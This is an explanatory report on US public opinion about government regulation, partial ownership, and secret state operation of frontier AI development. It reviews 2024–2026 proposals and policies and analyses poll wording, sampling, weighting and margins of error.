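# Public opinion on government control and secrecy in frontier AI development

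## What is a government-controlled AI project, and what would a survey about one have to ask?

A government-controlled AI project is a program in which a state decides who builds and who uses an advanced AI system, whether by owning the developer, commanding it or doing the work itself. The United States has no publicly known program like this. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the country's frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems that exist or are under construction. Since 2024, a congressional commission, a widely read essayist and several politicians have proposed or predicted a larger role for the state. The most far-reaching version is a classified project, whose details only people with a security clearance may legally see. Its usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Pollsters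 have asked the public about parts of this idea, and the results are easy to misread without knowing which arrangement the pollsters had in mind.

### Proposals for a national project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* contains the best-known proposal. Its top recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects U.S. national security, and all twelve members voted for the report.

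The commission named two steps for Congress. Congress would let the executive branch sign funded multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give the industry's supplies a "DX Rating", the top grade in a system that requires suppliers to fill the government's priority orders before other customers' orders. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

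Under the commission's recommendation, companies would do the work, and the state would set the goal and pay for much of it. This arrangement is best called government-led development. The recommendation mentions neither secrecy nor state ownership, but the name "Manhattan Project" suggests both, because the original project, which built the first atomic bombs, was an Army program that the government hid from the public. The Washington Times (2024) described the commission's model as a "secret World War II-era crash project". A person who hears "Manhattan Project for AI" from a pollster may well picture a guarded laboratory in the desert, although the commission's proposal was closer to a procurement plan.

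In his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted, plainly without regret, "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, with its last stage carried out in secret in a SCIF, a secure room for handling classified material. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) would follow, giving its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He expected the national security agencies to step in because China could still win the race and no startup could handle such a technology safely.

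On the day the commission published its report, a freelance journalist complained in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* that the case for such a race was "threadbare". The commission's introduction lends the charge some support. It lists AI with chips, aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries that Beijing subsidizes, which is evidence of industrial policy but not yet of a Chinese crash program for AGI. If China is not racing, a loudly announced American program gives it a reason to start. But if the prize is decisive, as Aschenbrenner assumes, a country that waits for better evidence may get that evidence too late. The main question is therefore how hard China is trying, which few survey respondents can judge. Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are themselves misdirecting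 AI policy.

### A ladder of state involvement

A government could leave AI companies alone, run a secret laboratory, or choose one of many arrangements in between. It helps to order these options from the least government involvement to the most.

| Rung | What the state does | Who builds the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Examines models that companies choose to submit | Companies |
| Binding rules | Sets legal requirements and punishes breaches | Companies |
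| Power to block a release | Can stop a company from releasing a model | Companies |
| Part ownership | Holds shares in the developers | Companies, with the state as a shareholder |
| State direction | Sets the goals and pays for much of the work | Mostly companies under contract |
| State operation | Decides who builds and who uses the AI | The state, or contractors under its command |
| Classified state operation | Does the same and withholds the details by law | People with security clearances |

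Testing, rules and the power to block a release are forms of government oversight. State direction is government-led development, and only the last two rungs are government-controlled development. A government can gain that control through nationalization, which means taking ownership of private companies or their assets, or by founding a public laboratory. The order of the rungs is rough, because a government could own a few percent of a company's shares and still have no power to block its releases.

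By December 2026 the United States was at the level of voluntary testing. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department center evaluate their new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model in progress counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days are counted back from the release to those partners, not from the public release. By October the Commerce Department had reviewed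 top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that each company promised internal controls on its frontier models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board to oversee them all. The government does none of the checking. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as industry self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding". On December 3 the companies agreed to have the internal teams and auditors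 in place by the end of the year and minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Binding federal rules for frontier models were still only a proposal. The accord's signatories accepted that it might someday make sense to turn it into law. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further with a bill to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI and create a Department of AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026).

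The power to block a release is a less clear case. Trump's June order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

Partial government ownership of AI companies had prominent supporters in 2026 but had not happened by October. In June, Trump spoke favorably to reporters about the idea, which Bernie Sanders also supported (Lichtenberg, 2026). In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds (cited in Moon, 2026). Asked that autumn about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026).

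State direction existed only in a weak form. Trump's "Genesis Mission" order directs the Department of Energy and various science agencies to adopt AI, and officials met 24 technology companies in December 2025 to coordinate the work, as Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. This falls short of a state-funded program to build AGI. In May 2026, the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Those agreements cover classified use of AI that companies had already built. There was no public sign of state operation, though that is weak evidence against a classified program.

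Meanwhile, the lowest rung had come to involve secrecy. Under the June order, the government measures models' hacking ability in a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models the framework covers. By early September the White House had not published the framework either. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies, urged Trump to release it and objected to a confidential process for priority access to frontier models.

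### Four things to accept

Someone who accepts a classified AGI project accepts government control, the particular agencies in charge, secrecy, and the goal of building AGI at all. A reasonable person could accept any of these and reject the others.

State control means that officials decide who builds the system and who may use it. A voter who wants the government to write safety standards is asking for oversight, which leaves companies in charge of building the system. A real project belongs to particular agencies and officials rather than to "the government" in general. The June order divides work on frontier models among the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the White House. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the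 Federal Trade Commission lead the White House task force on AI. A person might trust the head of a consumer-protection agency but not the head of the intelligence agencies, or the reverse.

Secrecy differs from the other three because it limits what a person can learn afterwards. Someone who accepts state control of a public program can withdraw her support if it goes wrong, but if the program is classified, she may never learn that it did.

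The aim is the easiest of the four to poll on and the easiest to over-interpret. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, in which 72 percent rated the importance of US world leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND concluded that the public agrees that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. That may be true, but a respondent can want American companies to lead without wanting anyone to build AGI, let alone wanting a federal agency to build it in secret.

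Majority support for each of the four features separately does not show that a majority supports all of them together. If 70 percent of respondents favored each feature, the share who favored all four could be anywhere from 0 to 70 percent. It could be 0 because the four groups of 30 percent who opposed a feature could together include everyone in the sample. If the four opinions were unrelated, the share would be about 24 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). To find the true figure, a pollster has to ask the same people about all four features and count those who favor every one, or describe the whole package in one question, such as: "Congress would pay for a program, run by the NSA, to build AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work. The program would be classified, so the public could not see its results or its failures. Do you support this, oppose it, or are you not sure?"

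### How to read a poll

A survey needs a good sample as well as good questions. For a probability panel, the pollster recruits members at random from the population, typically by drawing home addresses. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up themselves, often for small rewards. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast, and many AI polls use them. The AI Policy Institute, a research group that polls on AI, used one for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters, a narrower group than all adults, on June 10 and 11, 2026.

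Pollsters then weight the answers. Suppose that a sample of 1,000 has 800 men and 200 women, and that the population is half and half. Each man's answer gets a weight of 0.625 and each woman's a weight of 2.5, so that each sex counts for 500. The balance is now right, but half of the result hangs on only 200 women, and a few unusual ones among them can move it. A standard approximation for the loss is the design effect:

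design effect = n × (sum of the squared weights) ÷ (sum of the weights)²

The design effect from weighting is 1,000 × 1,562.5 ÷ 1,000², or about 1.56. Dividing the 1,000 interviews by this gives an effective sample size of 640, so the weighted poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

The margin of error expresses a survey's precision. For a simple random sample of n people and a share p, the 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is one half. With n = 1,007, the widest margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,007), or ±3.1 percentage points, but the AI Policy Institute reports ±4.2 for its sample of that size. Weighting is the most likely reason. The institute weighted respondents on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to people who failed its attention checks. Both steps make the weights more unequal,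 which widens the margin. The ratio of 4.2 to 3.09 is 1.36, and its square, 1.85, is the implied design effect, so the 1,007 interviews are about as precise as a simple random sample of 545. Reporting the wider margin is candid, since a pollster could have ignored the weights and printed ±3.1.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in who was sampled. For an opt-in sample, it also depends on the assumption that the volunteers, once weighted, think like everyone else. RAND's survey gives a reason to doubt this. People who were more familiar with AI rated American leadership in it as more important, even after the researchers controlled for sex, education and age. If people who take web surveys know more about AI than other people do, weighting on the institute's five characteristics may not correct for the difference. In 2023 the institute had the pollster YouGov repeat a set of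 its questions, and the results were close. That is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov also draws on an opt-in panel and could share the same bias.

"Not sure" answers deserve as much attention as the headline result. Many people have no opinion on an unfamiliar subject, and if a poll doesn't let them say so, they will make one up on the spot, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. The institute mostly used forced choices, which make respondents pick between stated options, but it also reported the share who were unsure. In one of these questions, 47 percent would allow a local data center under AI guardrails, 38 percent would ban it, and 15 percent were not sure. Without the unsure respondents, the split is 55 to 45 in favor of allowing it.

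The 9-point lead is less certain than the ±4.2-point margin suggests, because that margin applies to a single share. The margin on the gap between two options is nearly twice as wide, since when one gains a respondent the other often loses one. With an effective sample of 545, it is about ±8 points, so the true lead could be anywhere from 1 to 17 points. Estimates for subgroups are less precise. The survey had about 339 self-identified Republicans, and if weighting reduced precision for them as much as it did for the full sample, a result near 50 percent among them has a margin of about ±7 points.

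## Do Americans want the government to regulate frontier AI, or to own and run it?

Most Americans want the federal government to set safety rules for frontier AI, and most would let it block a risky release. A 2026 poll found more than two thirds in favor of moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Far fewer want the government to run the systems itself. In a RAND survey of 2,000 adults that asked who should run them, the US government ranked no higher than fourth among seven options. Across polls, people prefer the government to the companies when those are the only two choices, but they usually prefer independent experts or partnerships when those are offered too.

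### Testing and rules

Most Republicans support government testing of AI models, although their party is usually more wary of regulation. For its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), ARI surveyed 750 Republican voters between May 8 and 10 and told them that President Trump was considering a plan to let the federal government test advanced systems for national security risks before release. Forty-seven percent supported the plan strongly and 30 percent somewhat. Mentioning Trump probably raised support. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll of likely voters, reported in *AI Toplines* (2026), a similar question left Trump out and added the critics' objection that testing could give the government too much influence over technology companies. Republican support was 65 percent. Democratic support was lower, at 56 percent, perhaps because a Republican held the White House.

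Most voters prefer mandatory testing to voluntary testing. In the institute's poll, 65 percent wanted the law to require companies to submit their most advanced models for a federal safety review before release, while 22 percent preferred a voluntary review. Trump's order had set up a voluntary review eight days before the poll.

The institute introduced its question about rules by telling voters that companies understand the technology best, but that the risks could fall on the public and on national security. Voters then chose between "company-led safety standards", where AI companies would write their own standards and judge whether they had met them, and "government-led safety standards", where the federal government would do both. The government option won by 62 percent to 24, with 14 percent unsure, and it led among Democrats (67 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (57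 percent). Because "government-led" describes only the standards, the 62 percent were voting for government oversight, not government-led development.

Gallup's 2025 survey evidently let people choose more than one answer, and the government's lead shrank to one point. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 54 percent of adults thought the US government should write the rules for private AI developers, while 53 percent thought companies should write a shared set together. Only 16 percent would let each company write its own. The first two shares add up to 107 percent, so at least 7 percent of respondents chose both. Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before release, and 72 percent chose independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent each company. Support for government testing was therefore lower when experts were also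 an option than in the institute's poll, where 65 percent of voters backed a mandatory federal review and the only alternative was a voluntary one.

The institute recruited its voters from opt-in panels, so a probability panel is a useful check. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed such a panel twice in 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65 percent of adults said in February and March that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68 percent said so in June and July. The share who thought it had done too much stayed at 8 percent. The rise could easily be chance, since the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. Among the 1,241 people who answered in both waves, views moved 3.4 points toward "too little", with an interval that just includes zero. The level is much more certain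 than the trend, and majorities in both parties said "too little" in the summer, including 58 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats.

In its spring wave, the center also asked which level of government should take the lead. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent the states, and 33 percent were not sure. In the same wave, only 1 percent had no answer on whether the government had done enough. Americans are more certain that they want regulation than about who should do it.

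The *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites an August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 82 percent of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves and 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI. At least a quarter of the voters polled therefore distrusted the executives but did not support the agency.

### The power to block a release

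The power to block releases is the strongest a regulator can hold while companies still build the AI, and it polls better than almost any other form of government control. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) found that 81 percent of adults favored letting the government stop a release when a system turns out to be risky, including 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans. The firm interviewed 1,690 adults between June 18 and 29, when Anthropic and the government were in open dispute over a new model.

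Few people would argue for releasing an AI system that has been found dangerous, so it is easy to agree that the government should be able to block its release. Verasight's summary of the proposal doesn't specify who decides that a system is dangerous. This matters because a regulator that can stop a release over a company's objection has the final word, and only 49 percent of the same sample would give the government the final word in a dispute with an AI company. Independent review had more support than the power to block releases, with 89 percent wanting third parties to examine the most powerful models.

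A poll by the nonprofit Voice of the People gives some evidence that the support holds up after people are briefed. According to its page *Artificial Intelligence*, respondents learned about a proposal to test any new AI program that makes decisions with a large effect on people, for example in healthcare, banking or hiring. The government or an independent third party would run the tests, and a program that failed could not go into general use. In their final recommendation, 81 percent favored the proposal, including 76 percent of Republicans. The match with Verasight's 81 percent is a coincidence, because this proposal covers programs that need not be frontier AI, such as those that screen loan applications.

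### A share of the companies

Senator Bernie Sanders announced his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 2, 2026. According to Lichtenberg, it would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest AI firms. A public fund would hold the shares, and ordinary Americans would get dividends, voting rights and representation on the companies' boards.

Verasight tested the idea later that month with a split-sample experiment. Half the sample considered legislation that would make AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public, and 69 percent supported it. The other half heard that Sanders was behind the proposal, and 64 percent supported it. Without his name, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of independents were in favor. Republican support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it.

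The effect of the name on the whole sample is uncertain. Verasight's margin of ±2.8 points for 1,690 people implies a design effect of about 1.4 and an effective sample of about 1,200, or 600 in each half if the halves were equal. The margin on the difference between the halves is therefore about ±5 points, as large as the difference. The 11-point drop among Republicans is more likely to be real, though its margin would be about ±10 points if they made up a third of the sample. Either way, at least six in ten Americans supported a very large transfer of private property, which few people would have guessed from older polls about government ownership.

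Some polls have asked about government stakes in companies in general. In August 2025, just after Trump announced that the government would take 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, Napolitan News Service (2025) surveyed voters on federal stakes in private companies. Most disapproved of the general idea, but more favored the Intel stake than opposed it. By 43 percent to 32 percent, they also wanted the government to sell the Intel stock as quickly as possible. The Washington Times (2025) reported a poll from the same month on stakes in companies that matter for national security and receive taxpayer money. A year later, CNBC's All-America poll asked about government stakes in general, and 32 percent of voters were undecided, according to the newsletter Opinion Today. *AI Governance*, from Fathom, a nonprofit that works on how to govern AI, included a wealth fund among several policies for protecting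 workers in a spring 2026 survey.

| Poll | What respondents considered | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, in Opinion Today, 2026 | Federal part-ownership of US companies | 19% |
| Napolitan News Service, 2025 | A significant federal stake in a private company | 23% |
| Napolitan News Service, 2025 | The federal stake in Intel | 43% |
| The Washington Times, 2025 | A federal stake in national security firms that take taxpayer money | 62% |
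| Verasight, 2026 | Half of AI companies' stock in a fund owned by the public | 69% |
| Fathom, 2026 | A sovereign wealth fund that shares AI-generated wealth | 71% |

Support for ownership is lowest when pollsters ask about the federal government owning companies in general, and highest when they ask about public ownership in which people receive wealth from AI. The polls used different samples at different times, and no pollster changed only the owner, so it isn't possible to say how much of the 50-point gap between CNBC's result and Verasight's comes from the word "government". The gap is too large to blame on sampling, though.

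Money is the most likely motive for supporting public ownership. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a July survey of 1,000 adults, let respondents choose any of seven things they would ask policymakers to do about AI. The most popular, at 39.9 percent, was a tax on AI companies and data centers to pay for a dividend to all Americans. Fathom's 71 percent is a similar result, but it is less impressive than it looks because every worker-protection policy on Fathom's list won a majority, and retraining programs reached 84 percent. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* plausibly connects Verasight's June result to layoffs in the technology industry, but it also presents the result as a change of mind, which a single poll cannot show.

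Some supporters of public ownership may want to restrain the companies more than they want dividends. In a 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 percent of voters named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47 percent named big government. In 2019, 58 percent had named the government and 35 percent Big Tech. Someone who fears the companies might well want the public to hold half their shareholder votes. But voters in the 2026 poll were almost evenly divided, and people who dislike technology companies don't necessarily trust the government any more than before.

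A financial stake would not put the state in charge of AI development. Shareholders vote for directors, who appoint the executives who decide which models to train and when to release them. Some shares carry no votes, and a fund with exactly half the votes can block a decision but cannot pass one alone. Sanders's bill, with its voting rights and board seats, would come much closer to control than a dividend would, though supporters who heard only about a stock transfer may not have had that in mind. Even then, the fund's representatives on a private company's board would have no authority to classify its research or restrict it to people with clearances. A government can also direct development without owning shares, through contracts, priority orders or export controls. The 69 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how Americans would feel about a state project.

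### Who should "manage and operate" advanced AI?

Pollsters have seldom asked whether the government should operate AI systems itself, as opposed to regulating their developers. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the most direct attempt, from the same RAND survey that asked about US leadership in AI. RAND ran the survey on its American Life Panel in March and April 2025, and most respondents answered on a phone or tablet. RAND weighted the results to match Census Bureau figures for sex by age, sex by race and ethnicity, sex by education, and income by household size.

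Respondents began by rating how important it was that someone monitor the most capable AI systems, meaning those that rival or exceed human ability. The wording described the overseer as "a responsible entity (such as the U.S. government or a non-profit organization)". Forty-eight percent rated the importance at 10 out of 10, and 78 percent at 6 or higher. RAND then mentioned that increasingly capable systems were on the way and asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Each person could choose one answer, and the order varied at random:

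- the US government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- a foreign government
- no oversight necessary
- none of the above

"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among people who picked another option, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues present the shares in a chart, but the ranking in their text shows that fewer than one adult in four trusted the US government most to manage and operate advanced AI. "None of the above", the clear leader, and both partnerships finished ahead of the government, so if a quarter of respondents had chosen the government, the four shares would total more than 100 percent. Among respondents who didn't say "none of the above", the government's share was at most about a third, because both partnerships were ahead of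 it.

That is a weak result for the government, but it isn't a rejection, because the question was about whom people trust *most*. Someone who preferred a partnership might have accepted the government as a second choice. The partnership option also covers very different proposals. Sargent and colleagues describe public-private partnerships as arrangements in which, for example, the government issues licenses and companies handle operations, or the two jointly run secure computing facilities. The US-China commission's "Manhattan Project-like" program, with its federal contracts for leading AI companies, would fit that description. Respondents who liked the commission's plan might well have chosen "public-private partnership", and so might those who wanted light cooperation with no federal program.

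The wording also somewhat confuses operation with oversight. To "manage and operate" a system means to run it, but the answer "no oversight necessary" is about supervision, and the paper's chart is titled "Who should oversee advanced AI?" Some people who chose the US government may have wanted it only to regulate AI. If so, the share who wanted it to operate AI was even smaller.

The main uncertainty is what respondents meant by "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat it as the answer of people who had no opinion or preferred not to give one. The list had no "don't know" option, so these people had no other suitable answer to choose.

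Their own regression offers good evidence for this reading. It compares each of the other answers with "none of the above" while holding age, sex, income and several attitudes constant. The more important people thought US leadership in AI was, the more likely they were to choose another answer over "none of the above". For the US government the coefficient is 0.231, so each extra point of importance multiplies the odds of choosing the government over "none of the above" by e^0.231, or about 1.26, and going from a rating of 0 to 10 raises them about tenfold. The coefficients are also positive for private firms, both partnerships, "no oversight necessary" and even a foreign government. People who are keen on American leadership have no obvious reason to want a foreign government to operate the most advanced AI. The pattern makes more sense if people who care about the subject tend to pick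 a specific answer and people who don't tend to choose "none of the above".

The results by household income suggest the same thing. People in households with incomes of $100,000 or more had about three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above" as people in households under $25,000. Surveys commonly find more "don't know" answers among people with less money and schooling. A third of Annenberg's respondents could not say which level of government should lead, which also suggests that many Americans have no settled view about institutions.

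But distrust explains some of the answers as well. Nearly four in five respondents had just said that oversight mattered, and a person can want oversight without trusting anyone available to provide it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults that fall, one in five trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. The share was 35 percent among people who had never used AI and 31 percent among those who said they knew nothing about it, which fits the idea that uninterested people answer "no one." But it was also 30 percent among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact and 26 percent among those who did best on a quiz about what AI can already do, so lack of interest doesn't explain all of these answers. In a CBS News poll, majorities in every age group and at every level of education doubted that government policy will ensure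 the appropriate use of AI.

Some people may also have ticked "none of the above" because the answer they wanted was missing. RAND's list had no independent scientific body or nonprofit, although the previous question had named "a non-profit organization" as a possible overseer. Many people may have wanted such an option. Independent experts ranked first in Gallup's question about testing, and in Fathom's survey 71 percent trusted them to govern AI, compared with 61 percent for technology companies, 51 percent for federal agencies and 37 percent for elected officials.

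Carelessness may also have played a part. In an earlier American survey about AI, researchers counted "none of the above" as one sign of non-response. They report in *Appendix C* that this kind of non-response was associated with inattention, which they judged by how unusual a person's completion time was. The random order of answers in RAND's survey could have made matters worse, because if "none of the above" moved around with the other answers, some people saw it at the top of the list, where it makes no sense.

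People who picked "none of the above" probably had a mixture of reasons, and the question gives no way to work out how common each one was. The regression favors reading the answer as no opinion, but it only shows that these people cared less on average, which could hide a large minority of committed skeptics. RAND could settle much of this by replacing the one answer with "I don't know", "I don't trust any of these" and "someone else". The distinction would matter to anyone planning a national project, because people without an opinion might come to support it once they hear the arguments, while people who distrust every institution on the list probably won't.

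### Who should decide whether to build it?

A government could decide whether AGI gets built, and on what terms, without building it. Bryson Gillette's survey asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

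The firm interviewed people between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and defined two terms for them first. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. For both, international scientific organizations came first, national government regulatory agencies second, independent scientific organizations third, and the companies developing the technology fourth. The Future of Life Institute calls the agencies "a very close second" and says about half of adults favored one of the two kinds of scientific organization.

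The government did better here than in RAND's survey, where it ranked fourth at best, but that still isn't much support for a national project. The option was a *regulatory* agency, which suggests something like the Food and Drug Administration. Bryson Gillette did not offer a military command or an intelligence service as an option. Also, deciding "whether" to develop AI includes deciding against it. In the same survey, 17 percent said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40 percent wanted development to wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Some of the people who would give the decision to an agency presumably hoped it would decide against development.

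The order of the questions could have encouraged that hope, because respondents rated a list of benefits and risks before they were asked who should decide. Sixty-one percent called military surveillance and automated weapons a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 63 percent said the same of a massive concentration of wealth and power. Both objections apply with some force to a government-controlled project. But 83 percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop it, so the list did not push respondents only one way.

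People who scored high on the quiz about AI's current abilities put both kinds of scientific organization ahead of the government. Middle scorers, 61 percent of the sample, put government agencies first for superhuman AI and second for expert-level AI. Low scorers put technology companies first for both. High scorers were thus among the least inclined to leave the decision to the government, but they had little enthusiasm for leaving it to the industry either.

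### Nationalization and a national project

A limited web search found no poll since 2023 that asked Americans directly whether the government should nationalize AI companies or run a "Manhattan Project" for AI. One may exist, but the evidence people usually cite is indirect.

Verasight's stock question comes closest. A law that takes half of a company's shares is a partial nationalization, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, used the word "nationalization" when he attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's plan. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, also warned his peers that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the AI labs, as Lichtenberg reports. Karp has a point if he means ownership. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders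 (2026), argued for nationalization explicitly. But Verasight's respondents were judging a fund "owned by the American public", so the poll doesn't show how many of them would support a bill that transferred the labs themselves to a federal department.

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* makes the most confident claim on the other side. The firm, which also tests political videos to see which raise support for Democrats, concluded from its polling that the public's mandate is "not for the government to run the industry or hand out checks", but to protect voters and level the playing field. Its surveys, conducted from December 2025 to March 2026, partly support this. Fifty-four percent wanted the government to make sure there were new jobs for workers displaced by AI, while 17 percent preferred direct income support. But none of the questions Blue Rose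 presents is about the government running the AI industry, so its polling doesn't test that part of the claim. The firm may still be right, and RAND's result is some reason to think so.

By 56 percent to 22, Blue Rose's respondents wanted the government to step in with stronger price controls on big corporations. By 55 percent to 24, they said that technology companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates. Voters with these views are open to government intervention, and they might also accept public operation of AI if it were offered as protection from the companies.

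Fathom came closer to asking about government ownership. When people had to choose between public AI infrastructure and private companies, 50 percent chose the public option and 37 percent the private one. But "infrastructure" could mean anything from shared computers for universities to a national laboratory. Only 36 percent said it was "very important" that the government build public AI infrastructure, the lowest share for any item on Fathom's list and far below the 90 percent for child safety.

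A poll about a Manhattan Project for AI would also have to address the project's purpose. The original was a race, and most Americans say they would rather AI developers slowed down. In Fathom's survey, 83 percent supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. Gallup found that 80 percent favored keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent wanted to develop it as quickly as possible. Fathom's question mentioned no downside to delay, so 83 percent is surely more than would accept a slowdown in an actual race. Still, the majorities who want government standards, a government veto and slower development are largely the same people. They want government involvement to make development more cautious, and a crash program would increase that involvement while reducing the caution.

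## Does competition with China make Americans want a government project?

The main argument for a national project is that China may not slow down even if the United States does. Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI. Those who worry more about China are somewhat more likely to trust the US government to run advanced systems, but they are also more likely to trust private firms, by almost the same amount. When pollsters make people choose between leading and safety, most choose safety, though not with every question wording. A limited search found no experiment testing whether hearing about China makes people want a government project.

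### How much leading matters

Two large surveys measured how much Americans care about US leadership in AI, but they used different scales, so the lower headline figure in the later one doesn't necessarily mean that enthusiasm fell. In RAND's 2025 survey, 72 percent rated US leadership in AI at 6 or higher out of 10. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, in which 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in developing AI, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent called it not too or not at all important.

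Most of the gap comes from the cutoff each organization chose. RAND's scale ran from 0, "unimportant", to 10, "critical to U.S. national interest", so a rating of 6 is barely above the middle. Someone who gave a 6 would probably have told Pew "somewhat important", which Pew left out of its headline figure. RAND published the share of people at every rating, so readers can apply a different cutoff.

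| Survey | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | 6 to 10 | 72% |
| RAND, 2025 | 8 to 10 | 56% |
| RAND, 2025 | 9 or 10 | 44% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | At least somewhat important | 77% |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Extremely or very important | 43% |

It is unclear which number on RAND's scale matches Pew's "very important", so the table doesn't establish that opinion stayed the same. But both surveys are consistent with about four in ten Americans caring a great deal about US leadership in AI and another third caring mildly. Older people and Republicans care more. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. Among Republicans, 54 percent did, compared with 34 percent of Democrats.

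Americans are also more likely to think China is ahead in AI (36 percent) than the US (12 percent), according to Pew. According to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025), a Gallup survey found only 15 percent confident that the US will have the most advanced AI in a decade. In 1965, nearly half of Americans thought the US was ahead of Russia in space. People who think their country is behind might be more willing to pay for a crash program, but a third of the public in Pew's survey was not sure who is ahead.

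### What people choose when leading has a price

Almost anyone will agree that leading in AI is good if it requires no tradeoff, but Gallup also asked about a tradeoff in its 2025 survey. Vigers and Lall report that 79 percent of respondents said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. At least 59 percent must therefore have held both views (80 + 79 − 100). However, the question about rules didn't mention a rival, and a person can accept slower development without accepting that the US would fall behind another country.

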